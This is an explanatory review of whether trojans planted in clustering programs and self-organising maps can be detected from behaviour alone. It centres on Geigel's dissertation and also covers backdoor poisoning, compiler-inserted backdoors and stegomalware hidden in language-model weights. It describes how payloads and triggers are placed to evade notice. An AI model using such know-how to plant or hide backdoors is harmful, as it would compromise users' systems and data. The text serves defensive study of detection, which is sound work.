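# Can trojans in clustering and self-organising models be detected from their behaviour alone?

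## Clustering, self-organising maps and what a trojan in them is

Clustering sorts unlabelled records into groups whose members resemble each other more than they resemble other records. A program that finds structure in unlabelled data is called an unsupervised learner. People use these programs when nobody knows the right categories in advance, for instance to divide customers into market segments or malware samples into families.

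A trojan is a hidden function in a learner that stays inactive until a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the data. Papers on neural networks usually call it a backdoor. The payload is what the trojan does once the trigger has appeared, which could be running hidden instructions on the computer or moving records from one group to another. In the doctoral dissertation *Unsupervised Learning Trojan*, Geigel (2014) built such trojans for three unsupervised learners and asked, among other things, whether they would show "symptoms of compromise without analyzing the code". A symptom here is an observable difference from an uncompromised learner that is larger than normal variation explains. The symptoms an outsider could observe depend very much on how each learner works.

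### How the learners group data

K-means is the best-known clustering method. The user chooses the number of groups, k, and the program picks k records at random as the first centroids, the points that stand for the groups. Two steps then alternate. In the assignment phase, each record joins the group whose centroid is nearest. In the update phase, each centroid moves to the mean of the records that joined it (Leiber, Miklautz and colleagues, 2025, *An Introductory Survey to Autoencoder-based Deep Clustering*). The program stops when no record changes group. It aims to minimise the sum of squared distances between the records and their centroids.

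The manual page for scikit-learn's *KMeans*, a widely used Python implementation, gives an example small enough to work by hand. It has three points on the left, at (1, 0), (1, 2) and (1, 4), and three on the right, at (10, 0), (10, 2) and (10, 4), and k is 2. Suppose the first centroids are (1, 4) and (10, 0). The left-hand points are all nearer the first and the right-hand points all nearer the second, so the centroids move to the means of these groups, (1, 2) and (10, 2). On the next pass no point changes group, and the sum of squared distances is 16.

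Now suppose the random start is (1, 0) and (1, 2) instead. The two bottom points join the first centroid and the other four join the second. The centroids move to (5.5, 0) and (5.5, 3), and the program stops because every point is already nearest its own centroid. The sum is 125.5, almost eight times as large, and the grouping cuts across the obvious one. K-means falls into local minima, as the manual page warns, and the usual remedy is to run it from several starts and keep the best result. This complicates the search for trojans, because a correct program with no trojan can give two quite different answers on the same six points.

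The self-organising map, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the early 1980s, replaces the k loose centroids with a grid of nodes, usually two-dimensional. Each node has a fixed place on the grid and a weight vector, which is a point in the space of the data. (Centroids and weight vectors are both prototypes, stored points that stand for a group.) Feyereisl and Aickelin (2016), in *Self-Organising Maps in Computer Security*, set out the training loop. The program draws a record x at random and finds the winning node, the one whose weight vector lies nearest to x. It then pulls every node towards x by the rule

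new weights = old weights + h · (x − old weights), where h = α · exp(−d² / (2σ²)).

Here d is the distance on the grid between the node and the winner, α is the learning rate and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. With α at 0.5 and σ at 1, the winner moves half of the way to the record, a node one step away moves about 30% of the way, and a node two steps away about 7%. Both α and σ shrink during training, so the early steps arrange the whole grid and the later ones only adjust it. Because neighbours move together, nearby nodes come to represent similar records. The method is old but still in use. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Self-Organizing Maps* (Guérin, Chauvet and Saubion, 2025) lists recent uses that include epidemiology and the study of debt crises, and Feyereisl and Aickelin counted over a hundred papers on security alone, many of them on network intrusion detection.

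A trained map is hard to read as a list of vectors. The standard way to visualise it is the U-matrix (unified distance matrix), which Ultsch and Siemon devised. It gives each node the average distance between that node's weight vector and those of its immediate neighbours on the grid. *Self-Organizing Maps for the Exploration and Classification of X-Ray Sources* (2026), which applies the method to a catalogue of objects from the Chandra space telescope, colours the grid by this distance. High values mark the borders between clusters and low values their interiors. The paper also plots how often each node won during training, which shows where the data are dense. Drawing the U-matrix requires only the trained map, but approximating the plot of wins also requires the data.

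Adaptive resonance theory (ART) does not fix the number of groups in advance. Its first engineering version, ART-1, takes records made of 0s and 1s and keeps a template of the same kind for each group. *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, 2019) describes how ART-1 assigns a record to a group. The program scores every template against the record, picks the highest scorer, and calculates what share of the record's 1s also appear in that template. If the share meets a threshold between 0 and 1, called the vigilance parameter, the record joins the group and the template keeps only the 1s that the two have in common. Otherwise, the program tries the next-best template, and if no template passes, it opens a new group.

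The record 11110 has four ones and the template 11001 shares two of them, so the match is 0.5. At a vigilance of 0.4, the record joins the template's group and the template becomes 11000. At 0.7, the match is too low, and the record starts its own group unless another template matches well enough. *Deep ARTMAP* (2025), an extension of the theory, still relies on vigilance to set how fine the grouping is. Brito da Silva and colleagues observe that the problem of choosing the vigilance has replaced that of choosing the number of clusters, and they list dependence on input order among the open problems.

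Two properties of ART-1 bear on detection. First, it can start a new group when a record doesn't fit any existing one, so a batch of strange records may well show up as a new group, whereas k-means must put every record in one of its existing clusters. Second, the bits in an existing group's template can change only from one to zero, so if a template has gained a one between two inspections, the program has not followed the ART-1 algorithm.

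Deep clustering uses a neural network to turn each record into a short list of numbers, its representation, and groups the representations because distances between raw images or texts are a poor guide to similarity. Leiber and colleagues concentrate on autoencoders, networks in which an encoder compresses the record and a decoder tries to rebuild it. Sequential methods train the autoencoder first and then run an ordinary clustering method such as k-means on the representations. Alternating methods switch between improving the representation and improving the grouping, and simultaneous methods improve both at once. Other systems use contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give two altered copies of the same image similar representations.

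A common encoder in this literature has inner layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, which comes to about 1.7 million connection weights for images of 784 pixels and ten groups. Plain k-means on the same images stores ten centroids, or 7,840 numbers. Each centroid is itself a picture, the blurred average of its group, so a person can inspect all ten, whereas nobody can tell what 1.7 million weights are for by looking at them.

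### Where a trojan can sit

Geigel borrows Whalley's (1999) general definition of a trojan as a program that does something beyond what the user believes it is for, and that the user would not approve of. According to the *Introduction* from TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting trojans in AI, the trigger in a learning system must also be rare in normal operation, because otherwise the trojan would activate during testing and make users suspicious.

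An attacker can insert a trojan by controlling the source code, the training data or the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists all three kinds of control as powers an attacker may have in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

An attacker who controls the program can add instructions that look for the trigger and act on it. Geigel's trojans are of this type. They combine an altered program with specially made records, and the program does little until those records enter its data. An attacker can also tamper with a program without changing its source code. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) inserted a backdoor during compilation, the step that translates a finished network into a form the machine can run. Inspecting the training data or the training process would not have revealed the backdoor, because it did not exist yet.

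An attacker who controls the training data does not need to alter the training program. The unmodified program learns the link between the trigger and the wrong answer as it learns any other regularity in the data. The model needs spare capacity to store that link. A k-means model consists only of k means, so it has little room for a hidden rule, while the encoder of a deep clustering system has plenty.

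The third place is the learned weights, after training. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes attackers who edit a released checkpoint, the file that holds a trained network's weights, so cleaning the training data doesn't help. An attacker could do the equivalent to k-means by editing the stored centroids, but an edited centroid is no longer the mean of its group, which anyone with the data can check.

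Tampering in one of the three places can carry over to another. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) presents an attack in which altered training code creates poisoned examples while the network trains, without the attacker ever seeing the data. The attacker changes only the code, but the resulting trojan is in the weights. According to the paper, code inspection can find the attack, but a customer who receives only the trained network has no training code to inspect.

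Other attacks can spoil a clustering without any trojan. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) studies two attacks on an untampered algorithm, neither of which involves a hidden function or a trigger. In poisoning, the attacker adds records to make the whole grouping as bad as possible. In obfuscation, the attacker changes the features of certain records so that they land inside an existing group, while the rest of the grouping stays as it was. A similar attack on a trained classifier, which NIST calls evasion, uses a slightly altered input to fool a model that nobody has tampered with.

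Poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a learner learns. It is also one way to plant a trojan, and NIST calls this backdoor poisoning. Unlike other poisoning, it requires the attacker to give the trained model an input containing the trigger. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data later given to the model.

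One way to sort the cases is to imagine running a trusted copy of the program, from scratch, on exactly the same data.

| Kind of tampering | Is there a trigger? | Would the trusted copy repeat the odd result? |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan in the program | Yes | No, although the attacker's records might still form a strange group |
| Trojan in the training data | Yes | Probably, since it learns from the same tampered records |
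| Trojan in the learned weights | Yes | No |
| Plain poisoning | No | Yes |
| Input crafted to fool a sound model | No | Usually |

So a clean rerun is informative about the program and the weights, and says almost nothing about the data.

### What a defender can see without reading the code

Without reading the code, a defender may have one of three levels of access. The lowest is the cluster assignments alone, for example that record 17 went to group 3 and record 18 to group 1. The group numbers are arbitrary. In the six-point example, the left-hand points are in group 1 and the right-hand points in group 0, but another run could swap the numbers. Anyone comparing assignments therefore has to check which records ended up together and ignore the group numbers.

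At the second level the defender has both the assignments and the fitted model (the centroids, map, templates or encoder). The third level is the running program's effects on its machine, such as the files it opens, its network connections and its use of time and memory. Security software already works at this level. Geigel's review of earlier work includes a detector by Qin and colleagues (2010) that watched files, ports, system services and the registry, and combined them into a weighted suspicion score.

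The phrase "black box" tends to obscure the difference between the first two levels. NIST defines a black-box attacker as one who can send queries to a model and see the labels or confidence scores it returns, as a customer of a cloud service would, but who knows little or nothing else about it. Users of k-means can usually see more. A fitted model in scikit-learn exposes the coordinates of the centroids, the label of each record, the sum of squared distances and the number of passes, so nobody has to read the source code to get them. If a program did not report its centroids, a defender with the data and the final assignments could still recover them by averaging each group. A defender therefore has considerably more information in a black-box check of k-means than in one of a remote neural network.

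It can also check whether the average of the records in each group matches the centroid that the program reports. A mismatch alone doesn't prove anything. According to the scikit-learn manual, labels and centroids will disagree if the algorithm stops before it has fully converged, which can happen when it reaches its limit of passes (300 by default). A mismatch would be much harder to explain in a run that did converge.

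The other learners are harder to check. A defender can see a self-organising map's weights, but these depend on the starting values and the order in which the program drew the records, so the defender can reproduce them exactly only by repeating both. In deep clustering, the defender may have the encoder but be unable to interpret it. Some of the methods that Leiber and colleagues review, such as N2D and DDC, offer no straightforward way to assign a new record to a cluster, so a defender who wants to test a made-up input has to run the clustering again.

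More access is better, but the third level does not replace the other two. If a payload runs hidden instructions but leaves every assignment correct, it can be detected only by observing the machine. A payload that moves a few records to another group may have no unusual effect on the machine, in which case any evidence is in the assignments.

### Before the trigger, when it arrives, or never

Geigel's question about symptoms is really a question about timing, and it has three possible answers.

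- **Before.** The compromised learner already differs from an uncompromised one on ordinary input, that is, on data of the usual kind with no trigger in them.
- **When the trigger arrives.** The learner behaves as it should on ordinary input and differs only once the trigger is in the data.
- **Never.** Nothing the defender can observe differs, even while the payload is running.

Whether a trojan can be detected depends on the observer's level of access. The same trojan could stay hidden forever from someone who sees only the cluster assignments, but become obvious, as soon as the trigger arrives, to someone who monitors network connections.

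Clustering also makes it harder to separate "before" from "when". People train a classifier, test it and then use it, and a trigger normally appears in the last stage. Biggio and colleagues point out that clustering has no separate test phase, because the program groups whatever batch it receives. If the batch contains records that carry the trigger, they help determine the prototypes and can cause ordinary records to change groups. For example, if three records at (100, 2) are added to the six-point example and k stays at 2, the best grouping gives the new records their own centroid and merges the two old groups. The change to the ordinary records is conspicuous, but a sound program would produce it too, so it is a sign of strange data and not, by itself, of a trojan.

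Other users fit the model once and then assign later records to the stored prototypes, as scikit-learn's predict function does. A trigger that arrives at this stage leaves the prototypes unchanged unless the payload moves them. If they don't move, any symptom in the output is likely to affect only a handful of records, possibly in a single run.

"Before" is by far the most useful of the three answers for a defender. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot produce it on demand, so if a symptom appears only when the trigger arrives, the attacker chooses when it appears.

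## Geigel's unsupervised learning trojan and the signs it leaves

The dissertation grew out of an earlier attack on neural networks. Geigel (2013) trained a network on tampered data so that its weights encoded hostile machine code as well as the network's normal task. When one particular input arrived, modified software around the network read the weights back as instructions. The attacker in that scenario controlled the training data, the training process and the finished program.

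Payloads hidden in weights have since become a small research topic under the name stegomalware, and the results are discouraging for detecting them from behaviour. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, observe that neural networks tolerate small changes to their weights so well that an attacker can hide a sizeable payload with little loss of performance. Their defence scrambles the payload without trying to detect it. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output the same but changes the order in which the file stores its weights, so a payload that depends on that order is scrambled. *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (2025) compared this kind of shuffling with retraining and pruning the network. Earlier shuffles moved less than two thirds of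 a large language model's weights, while Wood and Stringer's moves all of them.

A k-means model has no such spare room, so the payload has to come in with the data.

### How the attack works

In Geigel's 2014 design, the altered clustering program groups all its input normally, including records crafted by the attacker. Added code then checks a property of the clusters, such as a centroid's position. If the property has the value the attacker chose, the code extracts the payload from the attacker's records or from the fitted model and runs it. The thesis lists many other properties the code could check, including a cluster's size, density or shape, its distance from the other clusters, and the order or timing in which records arrive.

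As long as the extra code only reads the clusters, it cannot change how ordinary input is grouped, so the assignments should show no symptom before the attacker's records arrive. This follows from the design, though Geigel did not confirm it by running the altered and clean programs side by side. The one exception, as the thesis points out, is that a badly chosen threshold might accidentally set off the payload on ordinary data.

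The trigger is a state of the whole clustering, which the attacker's records have to produce. This is much harder than attacking a neural network with labelled training data, where the attacker can train the network to recognise which inputs belong to the payload. Without labels, the attack works only if the algorithm itself puts the payload in a separate group from the ordinary records. Geigel calls this the density problem, because the attacker has to estimate where the ordinary data are dense and place the payload where the two distributions hardly overlap. The altered code must then identify which group is the payload, since the algorithm separates the groups but doesn't label them.

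Geigel uses two main measures of how well an attacker has solved the density problem. The degree of similarity, DS, is an error rate:

DS = (payload records in ordinary groups + ordinary records in the payload's group) / all records in those groups.

The degree of cluster distance, DCD, is a measure of separation:

DCD = distance between the payload's centroid and the ordinary centroid / diagonal of the box that encloses the data.

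The six points from the k-means example illustrate both DS and DCD. Suppose the three points on the right are the payload. If k-means finds the obvious grouping, no record is in the wrong group and DS is 0. The centroids are 9 apart and the diagonal of the 9-by-4 box is 9.85, so DCD is 9/9.85, or 0.91. Suppose instead that k-means gets stuck in the bad solution, with the two bottom points in one group and the other four in the other. If the group of four counts as the payload group, three records are in the wrong group, because it contains two ordinary records and lacks one payload record. DS is then 3/6, or 0.5. The centroids are 3 apart, so DCD falls to 0.30.

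The attacker wants a low DS and a high DCD. A defender can't calculate DS without knowing which records are the payload, but anyone with the data and the centroids can calculate the DCD for every pair of groups. This works against the attacker, because a payload that scores well is a group that is far from everything else.

### The experiments

Geigel attacked k-means, a self-organising map (in two ways) and ART-1. The four public datasets covered metabolic networks (KEGG, 53,414 records), household electricity use (about 2 million), sensor readings from the space shuttle (58,000) and a water treatment plant (527). The eight payloads were pieces of machine code, 51 to 428 bytes long, from a public database of exploits.

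Each run simulated an attacker who had intercepted part of the data, typically about a fifth. The attacker tested the attack on the intercepted sample with the payload in three different places, chose one, and then ran the attack on the rest of the data. For k-means and the map, the attacker chose using a score that rewarded a low DS and a high DCD. The score also gave extra weight to adding few records and staying close to the mean of the data, as proxies for stealth. In half of the runs, the attacker padded the intercepted sample with made-up ordinary records to imitate the full dataset.

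The rehearsals did not predict the real attacks very well. The correlation between DS in rehearsal and DS in the real attack was 0.80 for k-means and only 0.55 and 0.59 for the two map attacks. An attacker who can't rehearse accurately has a reason to add more records than necessary, and Geigel found one k-means case in which the number based on the rehearsal was too high.

### Signs in the k-means attack

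In the k-means attack, the payload records form a closed outline around the spot where a centroid is supposed to land. The payload activates if a centroid ends up inside the outline.

Geigel first illustrated this on 10,000 shuttle records with two clusters. Inserting the payload alone hardly moved the centroids. Geigel then added random points in batches of 50, all within a circle of radius 5, and at 400 points the centroids had clearly moved. A few records have little effect on a centroid. Even adding 400 records to a cluster of 5,000 moves its centroid only 7% of the way towards them, unless the new records form their own cluster. Geigel concedes that so many points at such a distance could raise suspicion.

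The full experiments needed far larger numbers. Each of the six test runs on the KEGG data had 42,730 ordinary records, and the thesis appendices give the following results.

| Records the attacker added | Share of all data | Does the payload start inside the ordinary range? | Did it activate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,111 | 10.7% | No | No |
| 2,902 | 6.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 2,228 | 5.0% | No | Yes |
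| 1,269 | 2.9% | No | Yes |
| 1,161 | 2.6% | No | No |
| 1,151 | 2.6% | Yes | No |

For the run with 2,228 records, the thesis gives a much larger number in one place, apparently by mistake. The largest injection failed, but one about half its size with the same payload succeeded. Over all three datasets, the trojan activated in 11 of 18 runs, and the attacker's records made up between 2.6% and 67% of the data. The 67% comes from the water treatment plant, where the attacker added 872 records to 422 ordinary ones, an increase that anyone who knew roughly how many records to expect would notice.

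The payload's position reveals it more often than its size does. In 14 of the 18 runs, the payload started outside the range of the ordinary records in at least one column, so checking minimum and maximum values would have caught it. Those 14 include 8 of the 11 runs in which the trojan activated. Two of the other three were in the water data, where the payload started inside the range but more than three standard deviations below the mean. In the third, the KEGG run with 2,902 added records, the payload started among the ordinary records. To detect it, a defender would have had to notice a concentration of records that made up 6.4% of the data in a place where records were already common.

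An even simpler check, a search for decimals, would have found all six k-means payloads in the shuttle data. According to the thesis, those data contain only whole numbers, but the payloads began at positions such as 24.16 and 201.21.

A defender who sees the fitted model can also check how it divides the ordinary records. All 18 runs used two clusters, so if the payload takes one centroid, most of the ordinary records have to share the other, whereas a clean run would have divided them in two. Geigel expected users to notice results that differed too much from previous ones, depending on how well they knew their data, and thought the radius and shape of the outline would be visible in a plot.

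However, these are all signs of unusual data, and a trusted k-means program would show them too on the same data. The only sign specific to the altered program is that it runs the payload.

### Signs in the two map attacks

The first attack on the self-organising map hides the payload in the weight vectors. The attacker's records contain the payload's values in one column and their order in another, and training pulls some nodes towards these records. Each value needs a node that represents little else.

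The map had 2,500 nodes (50 × 50), which was large for the data. The test runs contained at most 560 ordinary records and 113 payload records, so there were at least 3.7 nodes per record. Geigel then repeated one of the KEGG runs on smaller maps.

| Size of map | Nodes | Errors in the payload |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 2 |
| 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 7 |
| 30 × 30 | 900 | 57 |
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 94 |

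On the smallest map, the attack lost 94 of 113 values. When there are more records than nodes, a node has to represent several records, and its values become a compromise between them. A user who chooses a small map may therefore destroy the payload without suspecting it was there. The direct error counts are a safer guide than DS, which fell from 1.06 to 0.15 as the errors rose and would have misled the attacker. DS also can't be the error rate that Geigel defined, because a proportion can't exceed 1 and DS reaches 2.58 elsewhere in the map results.

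The attacker can compensate by inserting the payload more than once, since extra copies help it counteract the pull of neighbouring nodes. In one rehearsal, Geigel inserted 112 payload vectors twice, along with 140 intercepted records and 505 made-up ones, so the payload accounted for 224 of 869 vectors, or 26%. Even a single copy was a sixth of the data in the KEGG and electricity tests. In data where exact values seldom recur, repetition is itself a sign of the trojan, and a defender can count duplicates without running any clustering.

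The reliability of this attack is unclear. The thesis reports that the altered program recovered the payload in every run when it read the weights to four decimal places. But in one KEGG run, 105 of the 112 payload values had failed to converge under a criterion that required agreement only to the nearest whole number. It's difficult to see how reading the weights to four decimal places could have recovered those values.

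The second map attack targets the U-matrix, the picture of distances between neighbouring nodes. The map contains numbers that look meaningless, and the payload appears when the program calculates the distances for display. The attack's weakness is that the numbers it needs grow enormously from one row of the map to the next, and Geigel reports a "substantial spread" in their size. The densities in the appendices, mostly around 10⁻¹¹, imply values spread over billions, while the ordinary columns reach at most 539 in the KEGG dataset and 60,081 in the water plant dataset. Any data summary that included a maximum would expose this. Geigel acknowledges that such extreme values could lead to discovery "without much inspection".

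It didn't work especially well either. In the first KEGG test, the program mistook 105 of 560 ordinary records for payload. In another run, though, the only errors in the payload were in the padding at the bottom of the map, and they would not have stopped the attack.

### Signs in the ART-1 attack

ART-1 can open new groups, so it suits an attacker who wants the payload in a group of its own. Eight of the 12 test runs separated the payload perfectly, and none put an ordinary record in the payload's group.

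Geigel ran extra tests on KEGG data to see how the number of columns and the vigilance affected the attack. Ordinary values ran from 2 to 116 in the first column and from 1 to 509 in the second. The first payload's values ran from 170 to 225 in the first column and from 1,024 to 1,279 in the second, and the second payload's values were even further out. A range check on either column would catch every payload record in these tests.

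ART-1 requires binary input, and the conversion makes the difference more visible. An ordinary record needs 16 binary digits, with 7 for the first column and 9 for the second. The first payload needs 8 and 11, so every record grows to 19 digits. The three extra digits are 0 in every ordinary record, but two of them are 1 in every payload record. An ART-1 template keeps only the 1s that all its members share, so the payload group's template should keep both unless the group includes even one ordinary record. A defender who can see the templates could identify the group from those two digits. Geigel also set the unused columns of the payload records to zero, because random values would have disturbed the grouping, and acknowledged that this made detection easier.

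These two digits may also explain why the attack depends so heavily on the vigilance. If a payload record has 15 ones and shares only two with its group's template, the match is 2/15, or 0.133. In the vigilance tests, the separation was perfect at 0.13 and began to break down at 0.14. The main runs used different payloads and positions but had a similar limit. All eight successes had a vigilance of 0.14 or less, and the four runs at 0.16 or 0.19 misplaced between a quarter and four fifths of the payload. The attacker doesn't normally choose the vigilance, and a user who raises it to get finer groups will break up the payload by accident, much as a user with a small map would.

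In all 12 main runs, the payload started above the ordinary maximum in at least one column, though sometimes only slightly. One began at 117 in a column whose ordinary maximum was 116, and another at 120 against a maximum of 118. In both cases the payload's other column started inside the ordinary range. A strict range check would catch both payloads, but it would also flag many ordinary records. Geigel's random samples of 10,683 KEGG records had maxima from 92 to 116 in the first of these columns, so a defender who had seen only one sample would expect new data to exceed its maximum sometimes. These two attacks misplaced two thirds and four fifths of their payloads, but both also had a vigilance of 0.16, so their closeness to the ordinary data may not be the reason.

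### Does stealth cost reliability?

Geigel argues that stealth and accuracy inherently conflict in this attack. K-means separates groups by distance, so a payload far from the ordinary data is more likely to get its own centroid and also more likely to look like an outlier. Adding records pulls the centroid towards the target but makes the injection larger. On a self-organising map, each additional copy of the payload helps keep its neighbours from overriding it but makes it easier to spot. In ART-1, the payload must differ enough from the ordinary records to fail the vigilance test against their templates.

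The argument is plausible. If it is right, any attack that works reliably would leave signs in the data, which would help defenders. But the thesis supports the argument with a drawing of a gradient and leaves empirical tests to future work.

The k-means appendices allow a rough test. The part about numbers holds up fairly well. Leaving aside the failed KEGG run with 5,111 added records, every run in which the trojan activated had at least as many added records as every failed run on the same dataset. Geigel also noticed that, without the made-up ordinary records in rehearsal, the shortest of the three k-means payloads failed on all three datasets while the longest always activated. The part about distance does not hold up, since the trojan activated in 8 of the 14 runs where the payload started outside the ordinary range and in 3 of the 4 where it started inside. Four runs are too few to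 conclude that distance makes no difference, but there is no sign here that hiding among ordinary records makes the attack fail.

The U-matrix attack also fits the argument poorly. It is by far the most conspicuous of the four, but that does not make it more reliable.

The evidence has bigger gaps. Geigel chose the payload's positions at random and used the score to pick among three of them, whereas a competent attacker would search for a good one. The thesis describes its success rates as a lower bound for this reason. That is reasonable for success but not for visibility, since a better position might be easier or harder to notice. Geigel also ran no detector on the data, not even a range check, so the statements about what would arouse suspicion are judgements. Apart from the illustration with 10,000 shuttle records, the thesis does not compare the ordinary clusters with those from a clean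 run. DS and DCD measure how well the payload stands apart, but not how far the ordinary clusters moved, which a user with last month's results would see first.

In the thesis, Geigel asks whether compromised algorithms would show symptoms but never quite measures this. The tables contain much relevant evidence, though Geigel collected it for the attacker's purposes.

### A significance test that comes out the other way

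Geigel also tested whether any of the four attacks performed better than the others, and reported no significant difference. The arithmetic is wrong.

The method was Friedman's test, which ranks the competitors within each of several matched trials and asks whether the rank totals differ by more than chance would explain. There were six trials on KEGG data, and the best attack in each received 4 points and the worst 1. The totals were 22.5 for ART-1, 18.5 for k-means, 10 for the first map attack and 9 for the U-matrix attack. With N trials, k attacks and rank totals R, the statistic is

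F = 12 / (N · k · (k + 1)) · ΣR² − 3N(k + 1).

The squares of the totals add up to 1,029.5. With N = 6 and k = 4, the first term is 102.95 and the second is 90, so F is 12.95, but the thesis prints 11.125. Geigel compared the printed value with 12.838, the threshold at the 0.5% significance level, and accepted the hypothesis of no difference. The correct value exceeds that threshold, and correcting for tied ranks raises F further, to 13.63. Even the printed value exceeds 7.815, the threshold at the more usual 5% level. The attacks' scores therefore do differ, contrary to the reported finding.

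The practical meaning of this is less clear, because the score is based on the share of all records, ordinary and payload together, that the program misplaced. The k-means run with 1,151 added records failed to activate and still scored 97%, since the ordinary records far outnumbered the payload. For the same reason, an ART-1 run that misplaced two thirds of its payload took first place in its trial. The map attacks had only 560 ordinary records to dilute their errors, against 42,730 for the others, so some of the difference may come from the size of the datasets. It would be unwise to conclude from this test that defenders should worry more about ART-1 and k-means than about maps.

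A second set of tests compared runs in which the attacker did and did not pad the intercepted sample. The difference was not significant for k-means or for either map attack. Each comparison had only five to seven usable pairs, so only a very consistent difference could have reached significance.

### Detection methods left to future work

The thesis sketches several defences but tests none of them. One is to validate machine learning code better and separate duties, so that the people who write the program don't also prepare and run the data. Geigel's trojan needs both an altered program and planted records, so an attacker would then have to compromise both groups, or one group and a source of data. The validation involves reading the code, however, and Geigel expected the trojan to be extremely hard to find once compiled.

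Outlier detection, preferably by an independent party, needs no access to the code. Geigel suggests it mainly against attackers who put accuracy ahead of stealth. Judging by the appendices, it would have worked well against nearly all of these attacks, including many that failed. It would be weakest against attacks like the KEGG run with 2,902 added records, where the payload started close to the mean and each record might look normal on its own.

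Geigel also considers signatures, which are stored descriptions of known attacks like those in antivirus software. They could in principle be based on the properties that the altered code checks, such as a cluster's location or density. Geigel doubts this would work, because the attacker can vary those properties so freely that they would be hard to reduce to a standard pattern.

The last suggestion is to run a different algorithm over the data first. Geigel gives no details, but the results give some reason to think it could work. Each payload suited one learner with particular settings, and the map and ART-1 attacks worked less well when the number of nodes or the vigilance changed. A second algorithm could help without recognising the payload. If it put a few hundred records in a group of their own where k-means had spread them among the ordinary ones, or the reverse, the defender would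 at least know which records to inspect.

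## Telling a symptom from ordinary variation

A second algorithm will usually group the records a little differently from k-means, and rerunning k-means may also change the grouping slightly. A difference is therefore weak evidence of a trojan until the defender knows how much variation is normal for that algorithm on that data.

### Innocent reasons for a changed clustering

The six-point example showed that the numbering of groups is arbitrary and that a sound k-means program can reach a poor grouping from an unlucky start. Unlucky starts also occur with real data. *Deep learning-based stratification of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder from real-world data* ran k-means 100 times, with identical settings, on a neural network's learned representations of people. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance, the median agreement between two runs was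 0.46. When the control group was left out, leaving only patients, it was 0.56.

The user's choice of settings can affect the clusters as much as the random starting point does. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI programs that draft medical notes, sorted its findings into clusters. Changing only the random seed of the step that compresses the data gave 17, 20 and 21 clusters. Trying 24 combinations of three settings gave between 17 and 54 clusters. A group of 111 findings about allergies and medication stayed whole under one combination and broke up under the other 23. A large group can therefore disappear without any trojan if a colleague changes a setting without mentioning it.

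Even identical seeds and settings don't guarantee identical results. Bertrand, Mephu Nguifo and colleagues (2025), in *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study*, found that scikit-learn's k-means can give inconsistent results when it runs on more than two parallel threads. They suspect a fault in how the program manages its threads. More generally, the result of computer arithmetic can depend on the order of operations. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A discrepancy that small can only change the cluster of a record almost exactly halfway between two centroids, but that record may then affect later steps.

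Bertrand and colleagues suggest limiting the program to one thread. A defender who does this, and runs the suspect program and a trusted copy with the same seed, machine and software version, should get identical results from both. Any difference would then be a symptom. Most defenders can't set up this comparison. They may have only last month's clustering to compare with, or a learner whose seed they can't set, so they need a way to measure how large a difference is.

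### Measuring agreement between two clusterings

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares two clusterings by counting pairs of records, so the group numbers don't matter. Let A be the number of pairs that share a group in one clustering, B the number that share a group in the other, S the number that share a group in both, and T the number of all possible pairs. Then

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E), where E = A · B / T and M = (A + B) / 2.

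E is the value of S expected by chance, given the group sizes. Identical clusterings have an ARI of 1, and unrelated ones have an ARI near 0.

The two k-means solutions for the six points show how the ARI is calculated. Six points make 15 pairs, so T is 15. The good solution, which separates left from right, has 3 pairs on each side, so A is 6. In the bad solution, the group of two bottom points has 1 pair and the group of four has 6, so B is 7. Only the upper two points on the left and the upper two on the right are paired in both solutions, so S is 2. The number expected by chance is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, and M is 6.5. The ARI is (2 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or −0.22. Two runs of a correct program on the same data can therefore agree slightly less than expected by chance.

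Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how far knowing a record's group in one clustering helps to predict its group in the other. The usual formula is

NMI = I(U, V) / mean of H(U) and H(V),

where I is the mutual information between clusterings U and V, and H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, over the share p of records in each group. For the six points, NMI is exactly 0. One third of the points on the left are in the bad solution's group of two, and so are one third of those on the right, so knowing the side is no help.

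Clustering accuracy (ACC) is the share of records that match when each group in one clustering is paired with a group in the other so that as many records as possible match. Here it is 3/6, or 0.5, the lowest possible value when both clusterings have two groups.

Researchers mostly use ACC, ARI and NMI to compare a clustering with the true classes, which are "almost never available in practice", according to the scikit-learn manual. Someone who poisons a deep clustering system on a labelled benchmark can measure how far these scores fall, but a defender with unlabelled data usually cannot. Fränti (2026) points out in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* that all three measures can also compare any two clusterings of the same records. A defender can therefore compare the suspect learner with a reference model, a trusted learner run on the same data, but a high score then means only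 that the two agree.

A single score can hide the kind of change a payload would make. Suppose a learner divides 10,000 records into two equal groups and a payload moves 20 of them from one group to the other. The ARI between the original and altered results is 0.992, far higher than between many pairs of runs without a trojan. Fränti warns that ARI mostly reflects the largest clusters when sizes are unequal, and that NMI tends to be high when there are many clusters. In one of Fränti's comparisons, an algorithm put 18 of 100 clusters in the wrong place and still had an NMI of 0.96.

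Fränti prefers the centroid index, which counts how many centroids in one solution have no counterpart in the other. It should suit Geigel's k-means attack well. If a distant payload takes one of two centroids, both centroids from a clean run will be nearest to the remaining one, and the index will be 1. But the index doesn't track individual records, so the 20 records that changed groups would leave it at 0.

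### Comparing two maps

Self-organising maps are harder to compare because their layout can change without affecting their meaning. De Bodt, Cottrell and Verleysen explain in *Statistical tools to assess the reliability of self-organizing maps* that two maps of the same data can come out rotated, mirrored or twisted. Comparing nodes in the same corner of two maps is therefore pointless.

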